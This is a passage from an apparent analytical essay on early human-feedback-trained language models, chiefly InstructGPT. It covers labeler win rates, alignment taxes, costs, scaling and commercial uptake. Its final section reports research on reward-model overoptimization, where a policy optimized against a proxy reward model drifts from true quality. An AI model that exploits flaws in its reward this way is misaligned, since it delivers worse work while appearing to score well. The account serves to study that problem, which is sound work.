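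After this training, the 2B LaMDA scored higher than the 137B base model on sense (82% to 80%), specificity (75% to 50%), interest (23% to 16%) and safety (94% to 88%). It scored lower on groundedness, the share of factual replies that a known source supports (53% to 58%), even though it could look things up and the base model could not. The summarization results show the same pattern, but the larger model there was ten times the size of the smaller one, and here it is almost 70 times the size.

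Thoppilan and colleagues also tested the model in two narrow jobs, giving the trained and base versions the same opening prompt. When the model played Mount Everest for teaching, labelers marked 65% of the trained version's replies as helpful, against 18% for the base version. As a music recommender, the trained version scored 57% and the base version 31%. These figures are better evidence of usefulness than the general ratings, and they are less favorable. In about 30% of replies, the Everest version stated facts that labelers could not trace to a known source, and the music version gave a broken link in about 7%.

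### Books and web answers from OpenAI

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied the 2020 method to versions of GPT-3 with 6B and 175B parameters. The model summarized short passages of a book, then summarized those summaries, and repeated this until it had a summary of the whole book. For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The question was "how good is this summary, given that it is X words long?", which removed much of the reward for length.

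The human-feedback model clearly beat a model with only supervised fine-tuning at 175B parameters, and its lead was smaller at 6B. Both models did far worse than people. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and many read like lists of events. Missing context helps explain the gap. When the model saw only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for a character's hand, meaning a dance, it reported a proposal of marriage.

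Wu and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that Stiennon and colleagues had found too expensive. The same labelers wrote summaries and compared them, and the researchers trained 6B models on different mixtures of the two. A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries. Each comparison also took a third as long as writing a summary. This is decent evidence that comparisons help beyond the effect of careful data collection, at least for short passages of fiction and once a model is already fairly good.

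*WebGPT* has the strongest preference result of the group. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web through Microsoft's Bing, quote from pages and write a paragraph with references. The questions came mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Labelers judged accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, and 56% of the time they preferred the 175B system's answers to those people had written using the same browser.

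They also compared its answers with the most upvoted Reddit answers, using new contractors who had not seen the project's detailed instructions. The system won 69% of those comparisons with its references removed. The summarization study did not include a check with new raters. The Reddit answers are still a low bar, since many questions on the forum attract only a few careless answers.

The cost was a bigger obstacle to a product. The winning version picked the best of 64 attempts. Labelers preferred its answers to single answers from the supervised model 68% of the time, but each customer's question would have required 64 rounds of browsing and writing. Customers would also have weighed the service against a free search engine, and neither comparison tested that choice.

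### The group in autumn 2022

| System | Parameters | Raters and question | Compared with | Result | Status in autumn 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena, January 2020 | 2.6B | Online labelers: is each reply sensible, and is it specific? | People and four other chatbots | 79%; people 86%, chatbots 31% to 56% | Unreleased |
| BlenderBot, April 2020 | 2.7B | Online labelers: which would you prefer for a long conversation? | Meena | 75% win rate | Free download; a later version was a free website |
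| Book summaries, September 2021 | 175B | Labelers who had read the book: how good is it for its length? | Supervised model; people | Better than the model, far worse than people | Published samples |
| WebGPT, December 2021 | 175B | Contractors: which answer is better? | People with the same browser; top Reddit answers | 56%; 69% | Published samples and comparisons |
| LaMDA, January 2022 | 137B | Online labelers: is the reply sensible, specific, interesting? | Its own base model | 92%, 79%, 26%; base 80%, 50%, 16% | Model unreleased; small US trial in an app |

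Google gave outsiders little access to two of the five systems, Meena and LaMDA. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) noted in August 2022 that Google had released neither for other researchers to use. That month, Google began letting small groups of people in the United States try LaMDA through an app, AI Test Kitchen. In November, *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) used BlenderBot because Meena was still unavailable for public testing.

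Facebook, by then called Meta, was far more open. It had given away BlenderBot's code and parameters from the start, and in August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3, with 175B parameters, on a free website for adults in the United States. Visitors liked 4.0% of the large version's 9,197 messages, disliked about 3.0%, and didn't react to the rest. These were members of the public who had chosen to visit, some after seeing an advertisement, but likes don't measure whether they came back.

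### No sales from no attempts

By a simple count, labelers preferred five systems and none became a paid product. That should lower estimates of how well win rates predict commercial value, but by less than it first seems. Even if 45% of such systems eventually became paid products, a group of five would include none about one time in 20. The five are also not independent, because the two Google chatbots shared several researchers, as did the two OpenAI projects.

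A stronger objection to the count is that no company offered any of the five systems for sale. A preferred system earns money only if a company offers it for sale and enough customers then pay, so these five provide no evidence about how likely customers are to pay for such a system.

Companies had reasons to hold chatbots back that were unrelated to demand. LaMDA was still well below human level on safety, and Thoppilan and colleagues warned that people could use such a system to deceive others or imitate a particular person. Nakano and colleagues worried that references would make WebGPT's mistakes look authoritative. Shuster and colleagues recalled Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that hostile users had exploited in 2016. A famous company has more to lose from an incident like that than a small one. It is reasonable to infer that fear of embarrassment was the deciding reason, but the Google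 and OpenAI researchers wrote about these risks as safety problems.

Concern about reputation doesn't fully explain why some of these systems were off the market. Some were probably not good enough, in ways their headline scores did not show. A company that expected large revenues could have started with a narrow use where an offensive reply was unlikely, such as LaMDA's music recommender, but the recommender gave useful replies just over half the time. Thoppilan and colleagues called their model "just a recipe" from which production-ready versions might eventually come. Book summaries that lost track of the plot had an even more obvious problem.

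The lack of commercial results from this group is therefore little evidence about whether people would have paid for a good chatbot. It does count against using a win rate to forecast revenue, because an investor earns nothing from a system that is never released, whatever the reason. If one preferred system in six reached the market, and half of those found enough customers, a new preferred system would have about an 8% chance of doing both, before considering anything else about it.

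Testing an indicator requires low-scoring systems as well as high-scoring ones, but this group largely lacks low scorers because researchers mostly publish systems that win. Meena's test happens to include a few. XiaoIce was a live product, and the makers of Mitsuku, which scored 56%, sold a business version. Both were offered to the public despite their low scores, though this doesn't show how much revenue they earned.

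### What the API models had

OpenAI's instruction-following models, which Ouyang and colleagues described in early 2022, accepted whatever request a customer typed, while the other five systems each did one kind of thing, such as making conversation or summarizing novels. This difference was plain at the time, and it meant that the models' value did not depend on guessing which single task people would pay for.

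Ouyang and colleagues also used different test prompts. Most came from customers of OpenAI's API, whereas BlenderBot's labelers opened their chats with "Hi!" and WebGPT's questions came from a forum. Shuster and colleagues argued that data from paid workers is unlikely to match what real users want, because researchers' instructions determine what the workers write. Prompts from paying customers reduce that problem, but labelers, not the customers, still judge the answers.

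The most important factor in the model's chance of reaching the market was that OpenAI already had a way to sell it. API customers were paying for GPT-3, and a better model could replace it without a new product, brand or set of buyers. The public also used the model through other companies' software, which probably made an embarrassing reply less damaging to OpenAI than one from a Google chatbot would have been to Google.

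An observer in early 2022 could list these advantages but could not say how much each was worth, because only one family of models had all of them. They do not show up in a win rate either. Shuster and colleagues compared BlenderBot 3, a free chatbot that could search the web, with a paid model that could not, one of OpenAI's instruction-following InstructGPT models. On questions about recent news, labelers found BlenderBot 3 more current 82% of the time and more specific 76% of the time. They rated the two about equal on truth and interest, and found the InstructGPT model more sensible 57% of the time. To forecast sales from that test, an observer would have needed to know which of these five qualities customers cared about.

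## InstructGPT, January to March 2022

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made its new InstructGPT models the default on its API, and in March it published the experiments behind them. The 2020 summarization paper had not compared a 175B human-feedback model with a 175B model that had only supervised fine-tuning or a good prompt, which was the most important comparison for scaling. The 2021 work on book summaries made the supervised comparison, but only for one task. Ouyang and colleagues made both comparisons on prompts written by OpenAI's customers.

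### Where the prompts came from

Customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so at first OpenAI had few to train on. Labelers wrote the first set, which consisted of tasks they made up, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts for uses that people had described when applying for API access. OpenAI trained a supervised model on this material and released it as a beta in January 2021. Customers could try it on the Playground, a web page for experimenting with the models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on their prompts. It used these prompts in later rounds of training.

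| Training step | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Customers wrote only 11% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, but 80% of those for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. The labelers' 11,295 prompts came from a smaller number of distinct instructions, because the researchers made several prompts out of one instruction by swapping the examples attached to it. The researchers removed customer prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and took no more than about 200 from any one customer. The averages they published imply that around 5,000 customers contributed prompts for the reward model, and about as many for reinforcement learning.

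OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Researchers compared candidates' judgments with their own on which text was sensitive and how to rank outputs, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. They also scored the candidates' answers to delicate prompts. The main test used 3,196 prompts from roughly 1,800 customers whose data was not used in training. The median prompt was 49 tokens long.

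The researchers trained GPT-3 models of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters in this way. One 6B reward model scored the outputs of all three, because a 175B reward model was sometimes unstable in training and would have needed far more computing.

### A 1.3B model against GPT-3

Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues gave no direct win rate for this pair. They compared every model with the 175B supervised model, and the small InstructGPT did better in that comparison than GPT-3 did, even when GPT-3 had a prefix with worked examples. From worst to best, the methods ranked as plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a prefix, supervised fine-tuning, and human-feedback training.

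One of the published samples helps explain how a small model could win comparisons against a larger one. The prompt gave a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list. The 175B GPT-3 wrote the recipe's next step, which was to bake the dish until the cheese melted. The 175B InstructGPT also wrote the baking step, but then gave a list, with several quantities that were not in the recipe, such as a pound of ground beef. A labeler comparing the two would see a flawed list from one model and no list from the other. A small model can win many comparisons like this without knowing more than the large one.

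Labelers' more specific ratings fit this explanation. GPT-3 failed to attempt the task more often than InstructGPT did, and it more often ignored explicit limits such as "2 paragraphs or less". On tasks where the output should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. For a business that wanted to run its own documents through a model, these may have been the most useful figures in the paper, although they are averages over the three model sizes.

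### What a good prompt was worth

Two of the researchers held a contest to create a stronger baseline than plain GPT-3. Each spent an hour trying out prefixes that might make GPT-3 follow instructions, then entered their best two. The winning prefix was the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on a set of validation prompts.

In direct comparisons, labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to plain 175B GPT-3 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points) and to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time (plus or minus 4). The log-odds gaps are

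ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73, or 301 Elo points

ln(0.71 / 0.29) = 0.90, or 156 Elo points

If one score per model is enough to predict preferences, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the prefix that two people produced in an hour closed 1 − 0.90 / 1.73, or about 48%, of the gap that human-feedback training opened between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Given the margins of error, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 62%.

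For a customer who already wrote good prompts, the relevant figure is thus 71%, not 85%, and even 71% may overstate InstructGPT's advantage. The contest produced one general prefix for every kind of request, whereas a company with a single product could spend weeks on a prefix for that product alone, filled with examples from its own data.

The main test prompts probably suited InstructGPT because they came from people using an early version of it, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. These often included worked examples or an unfinished sentence. Labelers' preferences did not change much, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. The researchers left prompted GPT-3 out of this test because the customers had already done the prompting. The results are good evidence that the gain was real for existing customers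 as well as for newcomers who typed bare instructions.

In other respects the 71% preference rate understates InstructGPT's advantage. Most people are worse at writing prefixes than two OpenAI researchers. API customers also paid by the token, so a long prefix raised the cost of every request. The median request was 49 tokens, so the prefix could easily be longer than the request itself. Labelers compared only the outputs, so they had no reason to count the money saved by not needing a prefix.

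### A million academic examples

Other researchers had already trained models to follow instructions without collecting new human judgments. They used FLAN and T0, two collections of public academic datasets for tasks such as classification, question answering and translation, with an instruction added to each example. Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection, and used their reward model to pick the best checkpoint of each copy.

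Labelers rated the FLAN and T0 models about level with prompted GPT-3 and below the supervised model, which was trained for 16 passes over fewer than 13,000 prompts. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

The likely reason is that academic datasets contain the wrong tasks. Researchers like tasks that a program can grade, and customers mostly wanted something else:

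| Type of request | Share of customers' prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation (stories, advertisements, emails) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Questions about a given text | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

Generation and brainstorming made up 57% of the requests, and classification and question answering about 18%. Summarization, the task studied in the 2020 paper, made up 4%, so a forecaster who had only that paper would have had to guess about the other 96%.

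The comparison with FLAN and T0 also suggests that a rival would have had trouble copying the result with public data, which was a poor substitute for data that resembled real use. But labelers had written nearly nine tenths of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, so a company with no customers could have paid for something similar. The later steps would have been harder to match because they relied on tens of thousands of prompts that customers had supplied for free. The experiments do not separate the value of those prompts from the value of the labelers' rankings.

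### Win rates that do not add up

The 175B InstructGPT also beat the 175B supervised model, 73.4% of the time. That makes five published results for the same model:

| Opponent (all 175B) | InstructGPT's win rate | Log-odds gap | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 | 1.73 | 301 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79% ± 4 | 1.32 | 230 |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 | 1.27 | 220 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.4% ± 2 | 1.02 | 176 |
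| Prompted GPT-3 | 71% ± 4 | 0.90 | 156 |

Ouyang and colleagues ranked the supervised model above prompted GPT-3, so InstructGPT should have won more often against prompted GPT-3 than against the supervised model. It won slightly less often, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance.

The FLAN and T0 results are harder to attribute to chance. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons against the supervised model, a log-odds gap of −0.86. Under Bradley–Terry, InstructGPT's log-odds lead over the FLAN model should be 1.02 + 0.86, or about 1.87, which corresponds to a win rate of 87%. The T0 model won 26.8% against the supervised model, so the same calculation predicts a win rate of 88%. Labelers actually preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time over FLAN and 79% over T0, and both differences from the predictions are well outside the margins of error. Chaining the comparisons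 overstated the log-odds gap by about half.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that for half of all requests, all models answer equally well and labelers choose at random, while for the other half the better model always wins. Then a better model beats a worse one 75% of the time, whether it is one place ahead in the ranking or four. Given 75% for adjacent models, Bradley–Terry would predict 90% for models two places apart. Real requests are surely less tidy, but a mixture of easy and hard ones would push the results in this direction.

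Estimates that chain comparisons through a third model are therefore suspect. The implied 67% win rate of the small 2020 summarization model over one ten times its size came from such a chain and may be too high. The 48% figure for prompting rests on two direct comparisons, which avoids part of the problem, but it is still a share of a scale that does not fit these results very well.

### Whose judgment, and whose requests

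The InstructGPT test was closer to a market than the summarization study in several ways. The prompts came from people who had sought out the product. The instructions told labelers to decide borderline cases by asking themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help with the task. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. A fair objection to the 2020 paper was that its model had been trained on one group's taste and judged by the same group. The second group's results mostly answer that objection, although both groups worked for OpenAI.

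The labelers still had not written the prompts themselves, and they marked 7.9% of the test prompts as unclear in intent. The researchers generally told them to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. That was sensible, but it probably excluded many requests from lawyers, engineers and other specialists, who might have paid the most for a good answer.

Labelers also judged answers by OpenAI's standards, which included rewarding expressions of uncertainty. The researchers suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175B model began by explaining that nobody could accurately predict the result. Some of the labelers' preference may reflect this caution, which a customer could find tiresome.

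The prompts came from the Playground rather than customers' finished products because informed consent was easier to get there. A developer trying things out in the Playground might type in fifty ideas and build none of them, while one successful application might send the same template to the API a million times. Capping prompts per customer and removing similar prompts were reasonable ways to get variety, but they tilted the sample further toward experiments and away from heavy paid use. Generation and brainstorming made up 57% of the sample, but their share of paid use could have been quite different.

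For most of the project, customers also had to come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. That biased the customer base toward the company's social and professional network, whose members were presumably more curious about language models and more forgiving than the average business.

Finally, a single labeler judged most comparisons. This adds noise, which tends to pull win rates toward 50% and make a consistent advantage look smaller. The original labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they all have the same chance of picking the more popular of two outputs, that chance is about 84%, and a 71% win rate would mean that InstructGPT wrote the more popular output for about 81% of prompts. But a 71% win rate could also arise if a minority of people consistently preferred GPT-3, and these cases can't be distinguished with one judge per comparison.

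OpenAI encouraged labelers to rank outputs of similar quality as equal, and left these ties out when it trained the reward model. If it also left them out of the published win rates, those rates overstate how often a customer would notice a difference.

### What customers chose

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* reported in January 2022 that about half of the API's traffic was already going through InstructGPT before it became the default. Leike told the publication that customers with access to it already preferred it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the more aligned models were doing much better "from a simple market perspective".

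This is the best early evidence on the link between labelers' preferences and customers' behavior. Customers were judging answers to their own requests, were spending their own money, and could go back to GPT-3 at any time. The evidence also points in the same direction as the labelers' results.

InstructGPT's 50% share of traffic is hard to interpret. A few large customers could account for much of the traffic, so half of traffic may not mean half of customers. OpenAI had tested InstructGPT with select customers, so its share among those with access may have been higher. If they produced 70% of all traffic, a 50% share overall would mean that 71% of their requests went to InstructGPT. Some customers may have stayed with GPT-3 only because they had already written prompts for it, while others may have preferred it, for instance to continue a story in an unpredictable way. A single figure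 also isn't enough to tell whether the share was still growing. Once InstructGPT became the default, its traffic would rise whether customers preferred it or not, so later shares would be weaker evidence of preference.

Customers also used different models from the ones in the paper. The beta had begun as a supervised model. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the new default models had learned from the same human data by a "slightly different training method", which it later described as supervised fine-tuning on labelers' demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Labelers' judgments still decided what the models learned from, but OpenAI did not use reinforcement learning against a reward model. The traffic figure is thus evidence that customers valued models trained on good human data, but not that they valued the extra gain from reinforcement learning, which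 beat supervised fine-tuning 73.4% of the time in the paper.

Some press coverage also blurred the headline result. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported in Fortune that InstructGPT had about 1.5 billion variables against GPT-3's 175 billion. The 1.5 billion figure roughly matches the smallest of the three InstructGPT models, but the 85% and 71% win rates both belonged to a model exactly as large as GPT-3. A reader could have concluded that OpenAI was replacing its flagship with a model less than a hundredth of the size.

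Kahn also concluded more broadly that academic benchmarks may be a poor guide to what businesses want, as long as a model meets some minimum level of performance. The customers' requests support this. It is less clear that InstructGPT met that minimum for everyone, because the training made it worse at some tasks.

### Losses on benchmarks and a partial repair

OpenAI's researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, money or time that a developer loses by training a model to behave as intended. The first version of the human-feedback training carried a noticeable tax on public benchmarks. To reduce it, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary text back into reinforcement learning. For every answer the model wrote, it also practiced predicting eight passages from the data that GPT-3 had originally learned from. In simplified form, training now tried to maximize

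r(x, y) − β · log[ P(y | x) / P₀(y | x) ] + γ · log P(z)

where z is a passage of that original text and γ, which the researchers set to 27.8, controls how much weight the model gives to predicting it. The other terms are the reward and the penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. The researchers also tried simply raising the penalty. Even at 100 times its usual strength it did not restore the lost scores, and it made the reward much worse. Mixing in the old text worked better, although it doubled the training time.

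The scores below are for the 175B models. "Examples" means that the prompt included several solved cases.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Human feedback without old text | Human feedback with old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation, with examples (accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage, with examples (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD, no examples (F1) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
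| DROP, passages that require calculation, with examples (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples (F1) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation, with examples (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

F1 and BLEU measure overlap with a correct answer, and higher is better. When the prompt included examples, the repair recovered most of the losses and put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag. On DROP without examples, it recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost. This exception is awkward because InstructGPT's selling point was that it worked without examples.

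The repair may also have made the smallest model less accurate. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. Human raters found that the models with human-feedback training were generally somewhat more truthful than GPT-3, but the 1.3B InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size. An automatic scorer marked 29.7% of its answers as true, compared with 31.2% for the 1.3B GPT-3 and 54.6% for a 1.3B human-feedback model trained without the old text. These scores should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers acknowledged that the automatic scorer exaggerated the gains from human-feedback training. Still, the small model that labelers preferred to the 175B GPT-3 had not become more truthful than the base model it started from. Ouyang and colleagues had also claimed in the March paper that InstructGPT gave truthful and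 informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the version they published at a conference later that year, they claimed only that it gave such answers more often.

How much these losses mattered commercially depends on who bore them. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) argues that customers who care about a weakened ability can easily switch to a rival's API, and that in a competitive market even a 10% tax might be too much. But only a small minority of customers' requests resembled the benchmarks that suffered, and anyone who needed the old behavior could still select GPT-3. For most customers the tax was probably negative, as Leike also argued, because a base model is so hard to steer. A negative tax is called an "alignment bonus".

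### What it cost

Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took little computing compared with training GPT-3 itself. Training the 175B supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and training the 175B InstructGPT took 60, together 1.8% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations per second.

People cost more, but how much more is uncertain. On the conference checklist, Ouyang and colleagues said they had not disclosed labelers' wages and the total paid to them. Leike later made a rough guess that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, including software, labelers, computing and researchers' time. The process took about nine months. Most of the cost did not depend on the model's size, so giving the same training to a model one-tenth the size would have cost a company about as much.

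Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution", spending more on aligning existing models was "more cost-effective than training larger models". The conference version omits that qualification, so the claim reads as general, but the evidence supports the narrower wording.

Even the narrower claim needs some care. The experiments compared models with no human-feedback training to models with a first round of it, and a second round might well bring a smaller gain. OpenAI had also already paid for GPT-3, so it was choosing between spending a modest amount to improve that model and a very large amount to train a new one. The 1.3B InstructGPT also did worse than the 175B GPT-3 on some tasks. With examples in the prompt, it scored 55.9% against 79.1% on HellaSwag, and 27.7 against 39.9 on French translation. A customer who needed translation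 would have done better with the larger model, with or without human-feedback training. Overall, labelers most preferred the 175B model with human-feedback training.

The result suggested a much cheaper way into the market for a company without its own GPT-3. If computing grows in proportion to parameters, and a 1.3B model trains on as much text as the 175B one, training its base would take about 27 petaflop/s-days, less than half of what OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on the 175B model. Such a company would spend most of its money on labelers and researchers. OpenAI's labelers would probably have preferred its model to plain GPT-3 on everyday requests, but the model would be weak for customers who needed knowledge or accuracy. It would also compete with the 175B InstructGPT, which OpenAI was already selling through its API. According to *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model*, prices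 for the family ranged from $0.0008 to $0.06 per thousand tokens.

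## Evidence on how the gains changed with model size, 2021 to 2022

A company that had seen the 1.3B InstructGPT win comparisons against GPT-3 still had to decide whether to use human-feedback training on a small model, to save money, or on the largest model it could afford. The better choice depended on how the gain changed with model size. Several experiments published between September 2021 and November 2022 tested a range of sizes. Some measured accuracy on academic tests, and others measured preference, as judged by labelers or scored by reward models. The accuracy results depended much more on size than the preference results did.

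### Training that hurt small models

The earliest of these results came from supervised fine-tuning, without any human comparisons. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) described FLAN, a Google project whose datasets OpenAI later tested against its own. They trained a 137B base model on 62 public datasets, with ten instruction templates for each, such as a request to translate a sentence into French, and called this instruction tuning. They sorted the datasets into 12 groups of similar tasks and always tested the model on a group it had not trained on. With the best template for each task and no worked examples for either model, FLAN beat the 175B GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

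Wei and colleagues then repeated the training on models of 422M, 2B, 8B, 68B and 137B parameters. They tested the models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions from memory, and common-sense reasoning. The training greatly improved the 68B and 137B models but made the 8B and smaller models worse. They suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks had used up the small models' capacity, leaving none for new tasks. They didn't test this explanation. They also had no model between 8B and 68B, so the turning point could lie anywhere in that range.

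Three months later, Anthropic reported a similar reversal in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). Its researchers wrote a 4,600-word prefix containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. On two sets of Python programming problems, the prefix lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the 13B and 52B models. The prefix didn't change any parameters, so filled capacity can't explain the reversal. Askell and colleagues thought it confused the small models. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prefix slightly lowered accuracy at every size.

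Human-feedback training itself followed the same pattern. Bai and colleagues applied it to seven models from 13M to 52B parameters, each about four times as large as the last, and averaged accuracy over seven tests, including school and university exam questions, science questions and trivia. When the prompt had no worked examples, training severely reduced the small models' scores but improved those of the 13B and 52B models. With examples, the two large models did about as well as before training. Models that Anthropic had first specialized in code also got better at programming after human-feedback training on ordinary conversation. On TruthfulQA, where the 1.3B InstructGPT had done slightly worse than its base model, the improvement from training grew with model size.

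Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones. They also gave two reasons to doubt the exact trend. Most of their comparisons were between outputs of 52B models, so the data suited the largest model best. Their multiple-choice questions also listed the possible answers, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. This made some improvements look more sudden than they probably were.

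Larger size alone did not prevent models from losing abilities during human-feedback training. The 175B InstructGPT was more than three times as large as Anthropic's biggest model, yet it lost accuracy on reading comprehension and translation. Anthropic's seven tests covered neither task. Anthropic also used much larger reward models and did no supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations. The evidence suggests that large models could keep or improve many of their abilities through this training, while a 1.3B model was likely to lose some of its few abilities.

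### The size of the preference gain

Accuracy tests don't measure most of what labelers reward, so they can't show whether people would notice a larger gain in a larger model. Bai and colleagues had the most direct evidence on this. They compared human-feedback models of several sizes with the models they had started from, which they had already trained to behave as if Anthropic's prefix were always present. The two lines on a graph of Elo score against model size were roughly parallel, so human-feedback training added a similar number of Elo points at each size.

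They connected this to a regularity in training. If reinforcement learning changes a model's probabilities by a small amount ε, the reward usually rises in proportion to ε, because nobody has optimized the starting model for reward. The KL divergence from the starting model rises in proportion to ε², so the reward should rise in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. For much of training it did. When models of different sizes trained against the same reward model, their lines of reward against the square root of the KL divergence were again about parallel.

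This suggested a way to forecast a large model from a small one. For the same reward model and the same KL divergence,

reward of large model after training ≈ reward of large model before training + gain of small model

If a 13B model's score rises from 0 to 2 in training and a 52B model starts at 0.5, the forecast assumes the same gain of 2 and puts the trained 52B model at 2.5. Differences between scores are log-odds, so each trained model should beat its own starting point σ(2) ≈ 88% of the time, and the trained 52B model should beat the trained 13B model σ(0.5) ≈ 62% of the time. A developer could make this forecast before running any reinforcement learning on the large model. Bai and colleagues presented the method as a possibility that needed more study. They also found that, as training went on, labelers preferred the trained model less often than the reward model predicted, so the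 88% would probably be too high.

Two other comparisons show opposite trends. In the book-summary project, the human-feedback model's lead over supervised fine-tuning was larger at 175B than at 6B. But when Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained a 1.2B and a 6B model against the same reward model, the 6B model gained less because it started with better answers and had less room to improve. Each comparison covers only two sizes. Combined with Anthropic's results at seven sizes, the best single guess is that the gain stays roughly constant as models grow, though it could well rise or fall.

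Human judges may also stop noticing improvements. Before any human-feedback training, Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 comparisons between models of different sizes, all with the same prefix. Elo scores rose steadily with the logarithm of size from 197M to 13B parameters, then hardly changed from 13B to 52B. The researchers did not believe the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the labelers, who worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk with simple instructions and had a reason to finish quickly.

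If that is right, preference tests understate what a larger model can do. Another possible explanation is that people asking for help with everyday writing had little use for a model larger than 13B. In that case, similar customers would not pay four times as much for 52B. Testing the models on hard requests with expert judges could help distinguish the two explanations, but Askell and colleagues didn't run that test.

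### Reward models and how far to push them

The value of human-feedback training at larger scale also depended on how reward models improved. Askell and colleagues tested how well reward models chose between answers, compared with imitation learning, which trains a model only on the preferred examples. On tasks with degrees of quality, such as judging summaries, reward models did much better, and their advantage tended to grow with model size. On tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as whether a Python function passes its tests, the two methods did about equally well. The advantage on tasks with degrees of quality fits the customers' requests in the InstructGPT paper, most of which were for writing and brainstorming. The results gave less reason to expect gains from human comparisons in work that a computer can check.

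Large models also needed fewer labels. Askell and colleagues first trained reward models on millions of public judgments from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on a small set of comparisons for the target task. When that set had only 500 pairs, the first stage greatly helped models with more than about a billion parameters and had no effect on smaller ones.

The 2020 reward-model extrapolation did not show how hard a developer could optimize against a larger reward model before the answers got worse. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used the 6B reward model from the InstructGPT project instead of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained reward models of 3M to 3B parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, optimized a 1.2B language model against each one, and tracked the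 6B model's scores during optimization.

They optimized either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, the 2020 method of keeping whichever of n answers the reward model scores highest. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the gain in true score as

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is measured in standard deviations of the true score. The coefficient α sets how fast the score initially rises, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

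As a made-up example, a best-of-n curve could have α = 1 and β = 0.2. A second curve with β = 0.15 could represent a larger reward model, because β falls as reward models grow.

| Answers per request (n) | d | Gain with β = 0.2 | Gain with β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.54 |
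| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 1.66 |

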